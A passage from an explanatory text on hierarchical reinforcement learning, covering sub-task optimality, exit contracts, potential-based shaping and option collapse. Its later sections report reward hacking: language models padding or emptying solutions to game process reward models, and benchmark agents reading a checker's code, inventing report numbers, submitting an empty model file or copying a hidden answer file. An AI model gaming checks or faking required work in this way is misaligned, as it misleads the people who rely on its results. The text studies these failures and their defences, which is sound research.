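He accepts all this because a sub-task that doesn't depend on its context, like the taxi's "Navigate", is easy to reuse. An "Exit" that depended on the route from each door to the goal would need retraining whenever the goal moved. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) describes the same trade-off. Hierarchical optimality gives better solutions in some domains, but recursive optimality generally scales better because its sub-tasks can leave out more of the state.

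### The reward after the exit

"Exit" chooses badly because its calculation stops at the door. ALisp, a programming language in which a programmer writes part of a behaviour and leaves some choices open for learning, extends the calculation to the end of the task. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain how it splits the value of a choice a in state s into three terms:

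Q(s, a) = Qr(s, a) + Qc(s, a) + Qe(s, a)

The choice a may be a single action or a call to another sub-task. Qr is the expected reward while a runs, Qc is the expected reward from the end of a until the sub-task that chose it finishes, and Qe is the expected reward after that.

For the robot's first step towards the near door, Qr, Qc and Qe are −1, −2 and −12. For the first step towards the far door, they are −1, −4 and −4. Apart from any sub-reward the programmer adds, MAXQ uses only Qr and Qc, so it compares −3 with −5 and picks the near door. ALisp also includes Qe, so it compares −15 with −9 and picks the far door. ALisp can reach hierarchical optimality because the choices in each sub-task are based on the total return of the whole program.

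Qe is hard to learn. Qr and Qc cover only what happens inside one sub-task and usually depend on a few variables, such as the taxi's position and its destination. For a taxi on its way to a passenger, Qe includes the reward for delivering that passenger and for serving everyone who comes later. It can depend on nearly every variable in the world, so the number of values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

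Marthi and colleagues measured how much worse a learner does without Qe in a version of the taxi problem where the taxi chooses whom to serve and some passengers are more generous than others. A good choice weighs the fare against where the taxi will be afterwards. On a 6-by-6 grid with two passengers, the recursively optimal learner too often served generous passengers going to remote places. Its final policy was only slightly worse than the best, so leaving out Qe can sometimes be a sensible simplification.

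Their own method avoids learning Qe directly. Each sub-task learns the probability of ending in each possible state, and the level above passes down a value for each of those states when it calls the sub-task. In the maze, "Exit" would receive −12 and −4. This is the same repair as before, except that the system computes the numbers, so the programmer doesn't have to guess them.

Often a sub-task needs only some of this information, or none. If a sub-task ends in the same state whatever it does, Qe is the same for every choice and can be ignored when comparing them. For example, the taxi's "Navigate" always ends with the taxi at its destination and everything else unchanged. But if the state includes the taxi's fuel level, the route affects how much fuel is left, so the exit state is no longer unique. Marthi and colleagues expect unique exit states to be rare in practice. They give a more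 general rule that a sub-task needs exit values only for variables that it can affect and that matter to the level above. A taxi driver who owns shares can therefore ignore the stock market when deciding where to turn, even though it affects the driver's future wealth.

A designer can also supply the missing context by hand. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that MAXQ lets a programmer selectively restore hierarchical optimality by giving a sub-task the relevant features of the state as parameters. For example, "Exit" could take the door to use as a parameter.

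Designers still treat exits differently in different kinds of hierarchy. Liu and Jing (2026) note in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that an option's reward on exit can be the value that the level above assigns to the state, while a worker that follows commands can receive zero. A reward of zero does no harm if only one state satisfies the command, but if several do, the worker can make the same mistake as "Exit".

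### When the levels can learn separately

So far, the sub-tasks have finished learning before anyone judges the result. In practice, the manager and its workers often learn at the same time, and the manager's problem changes whenever a worker's behaviour does. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, give two conditions under which this still leads to a well-defined result. Take a worker's optimal policy for some sub-task and any other policy for it. Let g be the amount of sub-return that the other policy gives up. The conditions are

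D ≤ 2g and T ≤ g,

where D measures how much the two policies differ in where they end, and T is the difference in the task reward they collect on the way. D adds up the differences in probability over all possible end states, so it is 0 if the policies always end alike and 2 if they never end in the same place. Put simply, a worker that has almost mastered its sub-goal must look almost the same to the manager as one that has mastered it completely.

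Sub-rewards that look reasonable can break these conditions. Suppose a sub-task has two exits, one worth 1 and the other 0.99. A worker that always takes the exit worth 0.99 gives up 0.01, so the conditions require D to be at most 0.02, but D is 2 because the worker never ends where the optimal policy does. Judged by its reward, the worker has nearly finished learning, but everything the manager has learned about where the sub-task leads is wrong.

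A worker that gives up causes a less obvious failure. Say the best policy reaches the exit in 80% of runs, and in the rest an accident puts the exit out of reach. After the accident, one worker stays near the door while another goes to the far end of the building. Both earn 0.8, so g is 0, but they end in different places in 20% of runs, so D is 0.4. The sub-reward doesn't depend on where a worker ends up when it fails, although the manager may have to continue from there.

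The conditions also fail if the sub-reward and the task reward are given for different events along the way. Jonsson and colleagues use a grid of four rooms in which the learner collects treasures on the way to a goal. The sub-reward counts both the treasures and the correct exit, and they prove that the conditions hold as long as a worker has time to collect every treasure in the room and still reach the exit with certainty. If the sub-reward counted only the exit, a worker that skipped the treasures could do as well on the sub-task as one that collected them, but it would miss the task reward for those treasures.

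When the conditions hold, learning in parallel can reduce the number of attempts needed. For tasks with sparse reward, Jonsson and colleagues prove an upper bound on attempts that equals the bound for the comparable flat algorithm divided by the number of high-level states, here the number of rooms. In their experiments on grids without treasure, the number of attempts the hierarchical algorithm needed to certify its answer grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 11 by 11 rooms.

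However, in every case they know of that satisfies the conditions, the workers end in one particular state with probability 1. They conclude that either hierarchical learning is efficient only for sub-goals of that kind, or researchers have to find other conditions. The second possibility remains open because the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Even so, work on parallel learning in 2026 has arrived at the special case in which Dietterich's problem disappears.

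The conditions also don't guarantee a good result. The target is the best a manager can do with workers that are optimal for their own sub-rewards. In a version of the maze where only the goal carries task reward, and "Exit" earns 1 for the near door and nothing for the far one, both conditions hold but the robot still goes the long way round. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) defines the stronger property a designer would want, which is that fixing the best policy for each part leaves the best achievable result for the whole unchanged. Its method assumes that the hierarchy has this property.

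### Optimal skills and a short-sighted manager

Giving each part a single exit does not help if the manager calls the parts in a bad order. *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that has to collect n rewards scattered over a map and already has a perfect skill for reaching each one by the shortest path. Finding the best order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, and with ten rewards there are 3,628,800 orders. Designers therefore often use a simple rule, such as always going to the nearest reward.

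With n rewards, this rule guarantees only 1/n of the best possible return. In the worst case, the learner starts between two rooms, with one reward in the right room and all the others close together in the left room, very slightly further away. The learner goes right first, and by the time it has crossed to the left room, discounting has made the rewards there almost worthless. With ten rewards, it gets about a tenth of the best possible return.

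Zahavy and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule based only on the current distances and the learner's history can guarantee more than 24/n of the best return. Such a rule has no basis for choosing between equally distant rewards, so for every rule there is a map on which it reaches the valuable cluster last. Choosing the first reward at random and then following the nearest-reward rule improves the guarantee somewhat. In Dietterich's terms, this system is not recursively optimal because its top level is suboptimal, but a designer who tested only the skills would find nothing wrong.

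Timing can matter as much as order. A manager that waits for each sub-task to finish cannot respond when an accident makes another sub-task more useful. Liu and Jing constructed a small grid world with a reward of −1 per step to measure what this costs:

| The manager trained to | The manager in use | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each sub-task to finish | Waits | −12 |
| Wait for each sub-task to finish | Chooses again at every step | −11 |
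| Choose again at every step | Chooses again at every step | −8 |
| Choose again at every step | Waits | −14 |

The same manager policy produces both the best and the worst result. It is optimal when the system can revise its choice at every step, but does worse than the original when the system has to wait to do so. A part that is optimal under one way of running the hierarchy can therefore be a poor choice under another.

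### Entry and exit contracts

For many purposes, a hierarchy only has to be reliable enough, and it doesn't matter if a better policy exists. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, apply the engineering practice of giving every component a specification that people can test separately. The specification works like a contract with four terms:

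- the entry conditions, a set of states in which the part may start;
- the exit conditions, a set of states in which it should end;
- a time limit;
- a minimum probability of success.

A part satisfies its contract if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with at least the stated probability. One part can follow another if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. If only some are, the designer has to change the boundaries.

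For parts in a fixed sequence, the minimum probabilities multiply. Suppose the fetching robot reaches the kitchen with a probability of at least 0.99, grasps the cup with at least 0.97 and brings it back with at least 0.99. It then completes the task with a probability of at least

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951.

If each part succeeded with probability only 0.95, the guarantee would fall to about 0.857. The guarantee holds even if the parts' failures are not independent, because the contract for "grasp" covers all of its entry states, and the robot is in one of them however it got in front of the cup. Neary and colleagues prove the general version, in which a manager chooses among many parts and the task succeeds at least as often as a simplified model built from the contracts predicts.

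The sub-reward can be 1 when a part first reaches an exit state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the part's expected return then equals its probability of success, so training raises the same number that the contract specifies.

Neary and colleagues tested this on a simulated labyrinth with twelve parts, lava in some of the rooms and a 10% chance that any action would go wrong. The whole task had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.95. The planner first chose the shortest route, which went through the lava rooms, and calculated how reliable each part of it had to be. One part needed a success probability of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The planner put the lower figure into its model, switched to a route around the lava and set new targets for the parts on that route. Those parts met their targets. This took fewer than two million training steps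 in total, compared with about thirty million for a flat learner. Neary and colleagues say this comparison is unfair because their method started with knowledge of the entry and exit conditions.

Checking the contracts also reveals some mismatches between subtasks before any training. In the maze, a designer who wants the second leg to take at most 4 steps must exclude the near door from the entry conditions of "GotoGoal". "Exit" can still end at the near door, so the check fails until the designer restricts "Exit" to the far door. But if the designer allows 12 steps for the second leg, both doors are acceptable and the 15-step route satisfies every contract. The contracts only guarantee that the robot arrives in time, even if a better route exists.

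The contract doesn't cover side effects either. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the kitchen still meets the contract by reaching the kitchen. The designer can count this as a failure, as Neary and colleagues did with touching the lava, but has to anticipate it. Lasting effects are a little safer because they can make a later step fail. If the robot arrives with an empty battery, and the entry conditions of "grasp" include that state, "grasp" will break its own contract. A test of "grasp" will show this if it includes starts with an empty battery.

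This matters because the probabilities are estimates. Neary and colleagues ran each part 300 times from randomly chosen entry states, whereas their theorem requires a bound for the worst entry state. Even the average over entry states is uncertain after 300 runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula they suggest using, gives a margin of error of about 0.07 at 95% confidence. An observed success rate of 0.98 therefore supports a guarantee of only about 0.91, and three such parts in a row give about 0.75. In the labyrinth, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole system, so the estimates were good enough there, but this match doesn't prove that the theorem's bound holds.

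Later work has kept the basic idea. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) uses the same four terms and adds that a real system needs a mechanism to stop a part once it reaches an exit. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) extends contracts to teams of learners. A team can replace one part with another that satisfies the same contract without rechecking that the overall task is correct.

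### Bad fit or degenerate solution?

In the two-door maze, "Exit" gets the robot out of the room, as the programmer wanted, and the robot reaches the goal without exploiting anything. Taking 15 steps where 9 would do is clearly suboptimal, but the robot is still useful.

However, further training can make the robot do worse on the whole task here, as it does with a degenerate solution. Suppose a half-trained "Exit" uses each door half the time and walks straight to the one it picks. The robot then takes 12 steps on average. As "Exit" improves by its own measure, it stops using the far door, and the average rises to 15.

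Whether a solution counts as degenerate should probably depend on the size of the loss. If the robot's battery lasts for 12 steps, the fully trained "Exit" leaves the room perfectly every time, but the robot never reaches the goal. The robot that walks back and forth between the rooms forever is just as useless. Both cases are degenerate because they fail at the overall task, even though every part does its own job. The taxi that slightly over-favors generous passengers is not degenerate, because it loses only a little.

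Because no part is cheating, a designer cannot find the problem by inspecting the parts one at a time. A stricter test for leaving the room would not help either, because the robot does leave it. The designer has to compare complete runs, for example by training a second version with a separate sub-task for each door and counting the steps each version takes to reach the goal.

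## When a sub-goal is met in letter only

In the two-door maze, the test for leaving the room was sound. In other systems, the test is flawed, and a component can pass it without doing what the designer intended.

### A bicycle, a ball and a brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), one neural network kept the balance and another steered towards a target 1,000 metres away. A reward only for arriving would have been very sparse, so Randløv and Alstrøm added one for moving towards the goal. In one version, moving away carried no penalty. The program learned to ride in circles, because part of every lap led towards the goal and earned the reward again.

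Researchers call extra reward of this kind *shaping*, a term from behavioural psychology. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a similar bug in a robot that was learning to play soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so the robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

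In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the arm for the height of the brick's underside. Turning the brick upside down also raises its underside, and the arm sometimes learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it.

The bicycle and the soccer robot earn reward by repeating an event that is rewarded each time. The arm doesn't have to repeat anything, because it keeps earning reward for as long as the brick stays upside down. A general fix exists for the repetition, but it doesn't solve the problem with the brick.

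### What a circle is worth

Suppose a rider on a field of squares has to reach the far edge, three rows ahead. Each step into a closer row pays 1, and every other step pays nothing. Reaching the edge pays another 10 and ends the attempt. The rider can also go in a circle of four steps (forward, right, back, left), which pays 1 on the first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

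1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 25.4.

Riding straight to the edge earns about 3 for progress and 9.8 for the goal, or 12.8 altogether. A learner that maximises its return will therefore never reach the goal, even though it is able to.

Giving more weight to future rewards makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.95, circling is worth only 5.4 and riding straight is worth 11.9, so the rider would finish. But lowering the discount factor is a poor fix, because it also makes distant goals nearly worthless. A reward of 10 on the hundredth step would be worth about 0.06 at the start.

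The designer could instead subtract 1 for every step into a row further from the edge. Each lap then earns 1 for the step forward and loses 1 for the step back. The loss comes two steps later, so discounting shrinks it slightly. The lap therefore still earns about 0.02, and circling forever is worth about 0.5. The penalty fixes the rider's behaviour, and a small correction for the discount makes the fix work in general.

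### Rewards that cancel

The correction starts from a *potential*, Φ, which is a number that the designer assigns to every state. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the rider, Φ can be minus the number of rows still to go. With γ = 0.99, a step from the third row to the second earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. A sideways step earns 0.02 in the second row and 0.03 in the third.

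To see what a whole ride earns, add up the extra rewards, each with its discount:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first of these terms shrinks to zero if the ride goes on forever and Φ is bounded. It is also zero if the ride ends at the edge, where the potential is 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which for this rider is 3:

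| Behaviour | Return with 1 for each step closer | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the edge | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Circling forever | 25.4 | 3.0 |

Each lap would earn nothing without discounting and earns about 0.12 with it. An endless series of discounted laps adds up to 3, the same total the rider collects by going straight in three steps, so the extra reward cannot make circling better than finishing. It still helps the rider learn, because it rewards the first step in the right direction immediately.

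Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses, because every policy gains the same amount from a given starting state. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can make the learner prefer a worse policy in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use one safely. Multiplying the task reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it gives the learner no guidance.

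They traced some well-known bugs in shaping to extra rewards that do not have this form, and showed how to build potentials from distances and from sub-goals. The soccer robot's potential could be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. The robot would then gain about 1 at each touch and lose 1 when contact ended, so it would gain nothing by vibrating.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a humanoid robot that learns to run, notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. Studies that found faster learning with potentials had mostly used grid worlds and other small systems. The theorem also doesn't cover learning speed. A badly chosen potential doesn't change which policy is best, but the learner may take longer to find it.

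### A part without the task reward

The theorem guarantees that adding F to a reward preserves the policies that reward already favours. For the rider, F is added to the task reward. A worker under reward hiding never receives the task reward, so the theorem guarantees only that adding F preserves whatever the worker's sub-reward already favours.

Potential-based shaping does not close the gap between sub-reward and task reward that follows from Skalse and colleagues' theorem. In the earlier example, a gripper sets off its grasp sensor by pressing against the table. Adding a potential based on the distance between gripper and table does not change which policies are best for the sub-reward, and it may help the robot learn to press the table sooner.

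A designer might try to avoid the problem by giving the worker F alone. If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, all policies then earn the same and the worker learns nothing. If the potential at the end can vary, the worker learns to finish wherever it is highest. Take the arm with the brick, no discounting, and a potential equal to the height of the underside. The extra rewards add up to

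Φ(end) − Φ(start),

which is the height that the underside has gained. Moving the brick up and down repeatedly earns nothing, but turning over a brick 3 centimetres tall earns as much as lifting it 3 centimetres. The potential has removed the loop and left the faulty measurement in place.

The designer has to improve the measurement for the brick, for example by using the height of the brick's centre or by checking which way up it is. A contract can also reveal the mistake if "stack" requires an upright brick at entry but "lift" does not require one at exit.

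### Paying for every step of a solution

The same two faults appear when a language model learns to solve mathematical problems. The model writes each solution as a chain of steps. To help with credit assignment, researchers train a second model, a *process reward model*, to score each step. This setup decomposes the solution into steps that each have their own sub-goal (to be correct) and sub-reward, although one model writes them all.

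Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In their set-up, a correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its score, which was at most 1. They measured the result on MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Reward in training | Correct answers on MATH |
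|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Final answer only | 30.58% |
| Final answer plus step scores | 11.16% |
| Final answer plus clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Final answer plus differences of step scores | 30.68% |
| Final answer plus both repairs | 31.44% |

The drop to 11.16% came after a single pass through the training data, and later passes made the model worse. The model had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93), and eventually single words or emoji, which still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The return for this answer was 146, so the 5 points for being right made little difference.

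The labels used to train the process reward model probably contributed. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. This rule tests whether success is still possible after a step, not whether the step helped, so it will usually count an empty step after a good beginning as correct.

Researchers confirmed the problem by padding reference solutions with nonsense, such as "Step done", or with copies of a middle step. The step scores gave the padded versions a much higher return than the originals. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did not fix this, and dividing by the number of steps could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

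One of their repairs, clipping, replaces a step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. A good step then earns 0 and a poor one loses something, so no amount of padding can add to the total. The other repair gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. The step before the last keeps its full score, and the last step gets none because the reward for the final answer covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, they earn

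0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, 0.9 and 0,

which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Twenty more steps in the middle would leave that total unchanged.

The terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, but the reward is slightly different. Under the theorem's formula, the total left after cancelling depends only on the starting state. In Gao and colleagues' version, the total from any step onwards includes that step's own score, so training still favours steps that score well. The damage is limited because a step's score can add at most 1, while a correct answer adds 5, and writing more steps later doesn't change either number.

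The repairs prevent the collapse but add little else. Together they beat the reward for final answers by less than one percentage point, and on one of the larger models, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, they did slightly worse (76.00% against 76.42%). When the models chose their words with some randomness, the gains were mostly one to two points. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues say larger ones still need testing.

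### The worst step instead of the total

The collapse happened even though the model also received a reward for correct answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to adding up step scores. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step, since one mistake can ruin a proof. The paper proposes using the same standard in training.

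Suppose a solution has four steps. In the first two, the model restates the problem and makes a plan. The third contains an error, and the fourth follows from it.

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Makes a plan | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Makes an error | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Continues from the error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

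With sum-based credit, each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The opening steps get positive credit even though the solution is wrong, so training makes such openings more likely and an attempt at the calculation less likely. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a real solution from their training, and their model learned to think about problems without solving them. With minimum-based credit, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get 0. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, so padding brings no gain.

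The program approximates the minimum by giving each score rᵢ a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/T). With its setting of T = 0.1, the erroneous step in the example receives about 99.9% of the weight. The rest of the training code can add up rewards as before.

The process reward model was trained on human judgements of individual steps, then used to train three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum of step rewards collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step reward remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best version trained this way reached 49.3%, against 48.3% for a model that learned only from checked final answers. On one of the benchmarks, it reached the same accuracy as that model in about 30% of the training steps.

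Scoring a solution by its lowest step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues relied on step scores alone, the share of correct answers collapsed at training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The reported 49.3% comes from the best saved version, so it does not reflect this collapse. The model had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score does not depend on whether anything follows it. A polite phrase contains no mistake, so it scores well, and a solution with only that phrase has no worse step to bring down the minimum.

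The minimum therefore removes the incentive to write too much, but an incentive to write too little remains. A third degenerate solution came from the baseline that the training algorithm subtracts to judge whether a solution is better than average. The algorithm computes this baseline from other solutions to the same problem. One version subtracted it once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The model learned to put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

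Training with the minimum stayed stable when Cheng and colleagues supplied the correct answers to about 800 of their 8,000 problems. Adding these answers raised the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.3% to 53.3%, but nearly all of that rise came from a single benchmark, where the score went from 60.0% to 82.5%. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, but more evenly across benchmarks. The version that used sums collapsed with or without these answers.

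Checking the answer is not completely safe either. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model produced long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer checker. The run collapsed five training steps after the first of these appeared. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model repeated itself in ways their detector missed.

### Padded messages and needless tool calls

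In a team of language models, a designer can also reward each message that a sub-agent sends, or each successful use of a tool such as a search engine. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes how both rewards fail. If a judge or a process reward model scores messages, the agents pad them to collect partial credit. Researchers have seen this in systems where models debate one another, and one such system rewards agents for resolving the debate instead. If successful tool calls earn a reward, the agents make many redundant calls, much as the soccer robot kept touching the ball. Two methods in the survey make the reward for a tool call depend on whether the task succeeds afterwards.

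That repair gives the part some of the task reward back. It stops an agent from earning reward for searches when the task fails, but if each search in a successful task still earned something, the agent would have a reason to add more. Limiting the total reward for searches, as in Gao and colleagues' repairs, would deal with this.

The survey also hypothesizes, more generally, that denser rewards create more openings for abuse. A system that learns from the final result, step scores, tool use and a judge's opinion gives the agents four ways to raise their reward, and only the final result is checked against the truth. Bonuses for delegating work add a fifth. As evidence, the survey observes that methods with many extra rewards typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. It does not treat the hypothesis as established, because the methods use different baselines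 and tasks and so can't be compared directly.

The experiments with process rewards support a narrower version of this claim. Adding step scores gave the model a way to exploit the reward that a reward for final answers did not, and the model found it quickly. But the scores did little harm once Gao and colleagues had bounded their total, and combining them by taking the minimum made learning about three times as fast for a while. How a designer combines the rewards probably matters at least as much as how many there are.

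### How often agents take the shortcut

Models that have finished training can bring these habits to new tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often language-model agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. The agents could use a command line and run programs, and they worked on tasks from four families, such as analysing logs or building a data pipeline, each with six steps. In the chained version, an agent had to do several tasks in order because later tasks used files from earlier ones. A program that the agent could not access recomputed the answers, and another searched the record of each run for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

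In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, had to train a small prediction model, evaluate it and submit a report. The submission checker required a model file and three numbers in the report. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three plausible numbers and submitted an empty file as the model. The submission passed every automatic check. In another task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found an answer file that the task had never mentioned and copied the answers from it in two calls.

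Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The share for o3 was 11.8%. The most common type, at 31% of exploits, was faking the result of required work instead of doing it, as in the report with invented numbers.

Small differences between models deserve little weight. Thaman describes each model as completing about 60 separately scored steps per family and a few chains, so a single exploit should give a rate above 1%, yet some published rates for a single family are as low as 0.3%. The large differences are more reliable. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The main difference is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned its later skills by reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-V3 relied more on imitating examples. Thaman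 calls this comparison strong evidence of an association, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models' whole later training differed.

Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. In every family, the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer tell whether its honest work will pass. If so, the jump depends more on where the hidden test comes than on the chain's length, and a chain of easily checked steps might not show it.

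The exploit rate also rose for all 13 models when the tasks were harder. Thaman's harder versions had more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase is statistically significant on its own. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released more capable ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the newest agents cheat.

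Thaman removed the agents' access to files they did not need, protected the files used for grading, verified individual steps and rejected any output in the wrong format. The overall exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Stricter tests therefore help prevent sub-goals from being met in letter only, with little effect on task success. The 0.8% is a lower bound, because it counts only the exploits that Thaman's program could detect.

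## When the hierarchy collapses

A designer can stop a part from gaming its sub-reward by giving it none and training every part on the task reward. A "grasp" skill that earns nothing until the cup arrives gains nothing by fooling its sensor. However, this kind of training often leaves a hierarchy in name only. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe two forms of this collapse:

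- Options shrink to a single step. The manager chooses again at every step, so choosing an option amounts to choosing an action.
- One option runs for the whole task. The manager chooses once, and a single policy does all the work.

When the hierarchy collapses, the system becomes a flat learner with levels it doesn't use. Johnson and Weitzenfeld show two paths taken by a navigation learner, which switched between three options on the healthy path but used one option throughout the collapsed one. They attribute the collapse to poorly chosen training settings. The settings matter only because the task reward gives the learner no incentive to keep its levels.

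### Options without sub-rewards

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the design that Johnson and Weitzenfeld used. The designer only has to choose the number of options. Every option can start in any state, and the system learns three things together from the task reward: the manager's policy for choosing options, each option's policy for choosing actions, and each option's stopping probability β, which varies from state to state. A *critic* estimates returns, which the system uses to learn the other three.

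When the system arrives in a state with an option running, the return it can expect is

U = (1 − β) · Q + β · V,

where Q is the expected return if the option continues and V is the expected return if the manager chooses again. Rearranging gives

U = Q − β · A, with A = Q − V.

A is the option's *advantage*. If A is positive, continuing the option is better than choosing again, so a smaller β increases U. If A is negative, a larger β increases U. Training therefore changes β in proportion to −A. Bacon and colleagues proved that these changes follow the gradient of the return for the whole task, a guarantee that training on a sub-reward lacks.

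The option-critic method can find sensible options. In a four-room world where the goal moved after 1,000 attempts, it recovered faster than two flat learners. Its options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as sub-goals. In the Atari game Seaquest, a learner with two options came to use one for going up and the other for going down.

### Why options shrink

Bacon and colleagues also noticed that options became shorter as training went on. They expected this, because single actions are in theory enough to solve any task of this kind. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) goes further and predicts that options that learn to maximise return will disappear in the long run.

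Klissarov and colleagues compare the learner to a programmer. Someone with plenty of time and only one program to write might do best in assembly language, which gives precise control over the machine. Higher-level languages suit people who write many programs or have to change them later. A learner that trains on a single task is like the first programmer, since it gets no reward for learning skills it could reuse elsewhere.

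This explains why long options earn nothing extra. The drift towards short ones during training comes from the rule for β. If the manager always picks the option with the highest estimated value, V equals the highest Q, so the best option has an advantage of 0 and every other option has a negative one. Only a positive advantage lowers β, so the rule never lowers it.

Suppose "go to the kitchen" is running and both it and another option are worth 0.50. The critic's estimates contain errors, so on one visit to a state it estimates 0.50 for the running option and 0.52 for the other. A is then −0.02, and training raises β. On the next visit, it estimates 0.50 and 0.48. The running option now looks best, so A is 0 and β doesn't change. Because errors that favour the other option raise β and errors that favour the running option don't lower it, β climbs towards 1. Having the manager sometimes choose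 at random lowers V slightly, but this hardly helps when the options are nearly equal.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) give the same diagnosis in *The Termination Critic*. They point out that another option often looks better during learning, and that this can be simply because the estimates are noisy.

### A price for switching

Bacon and colleagues dealt with the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, turned this into a general method with a rationale. Choosing an option takes computation, they argue, while following one costs little, so good options are those that let a learner with limited time decide quickly. Their learner pays a *deliberation cost*, η, whenever it switches. The stopping probability then changes in proportion to

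−(A + η)

instead of −A. With η = 0.03, the two visits in the example give −0.01 and −0.03. Training lowers β both times, and the option lasts longer.

Longer options also spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is η(1 − γκ). This is η for a one-step option (κ = 0) and about 0.11η when γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9.

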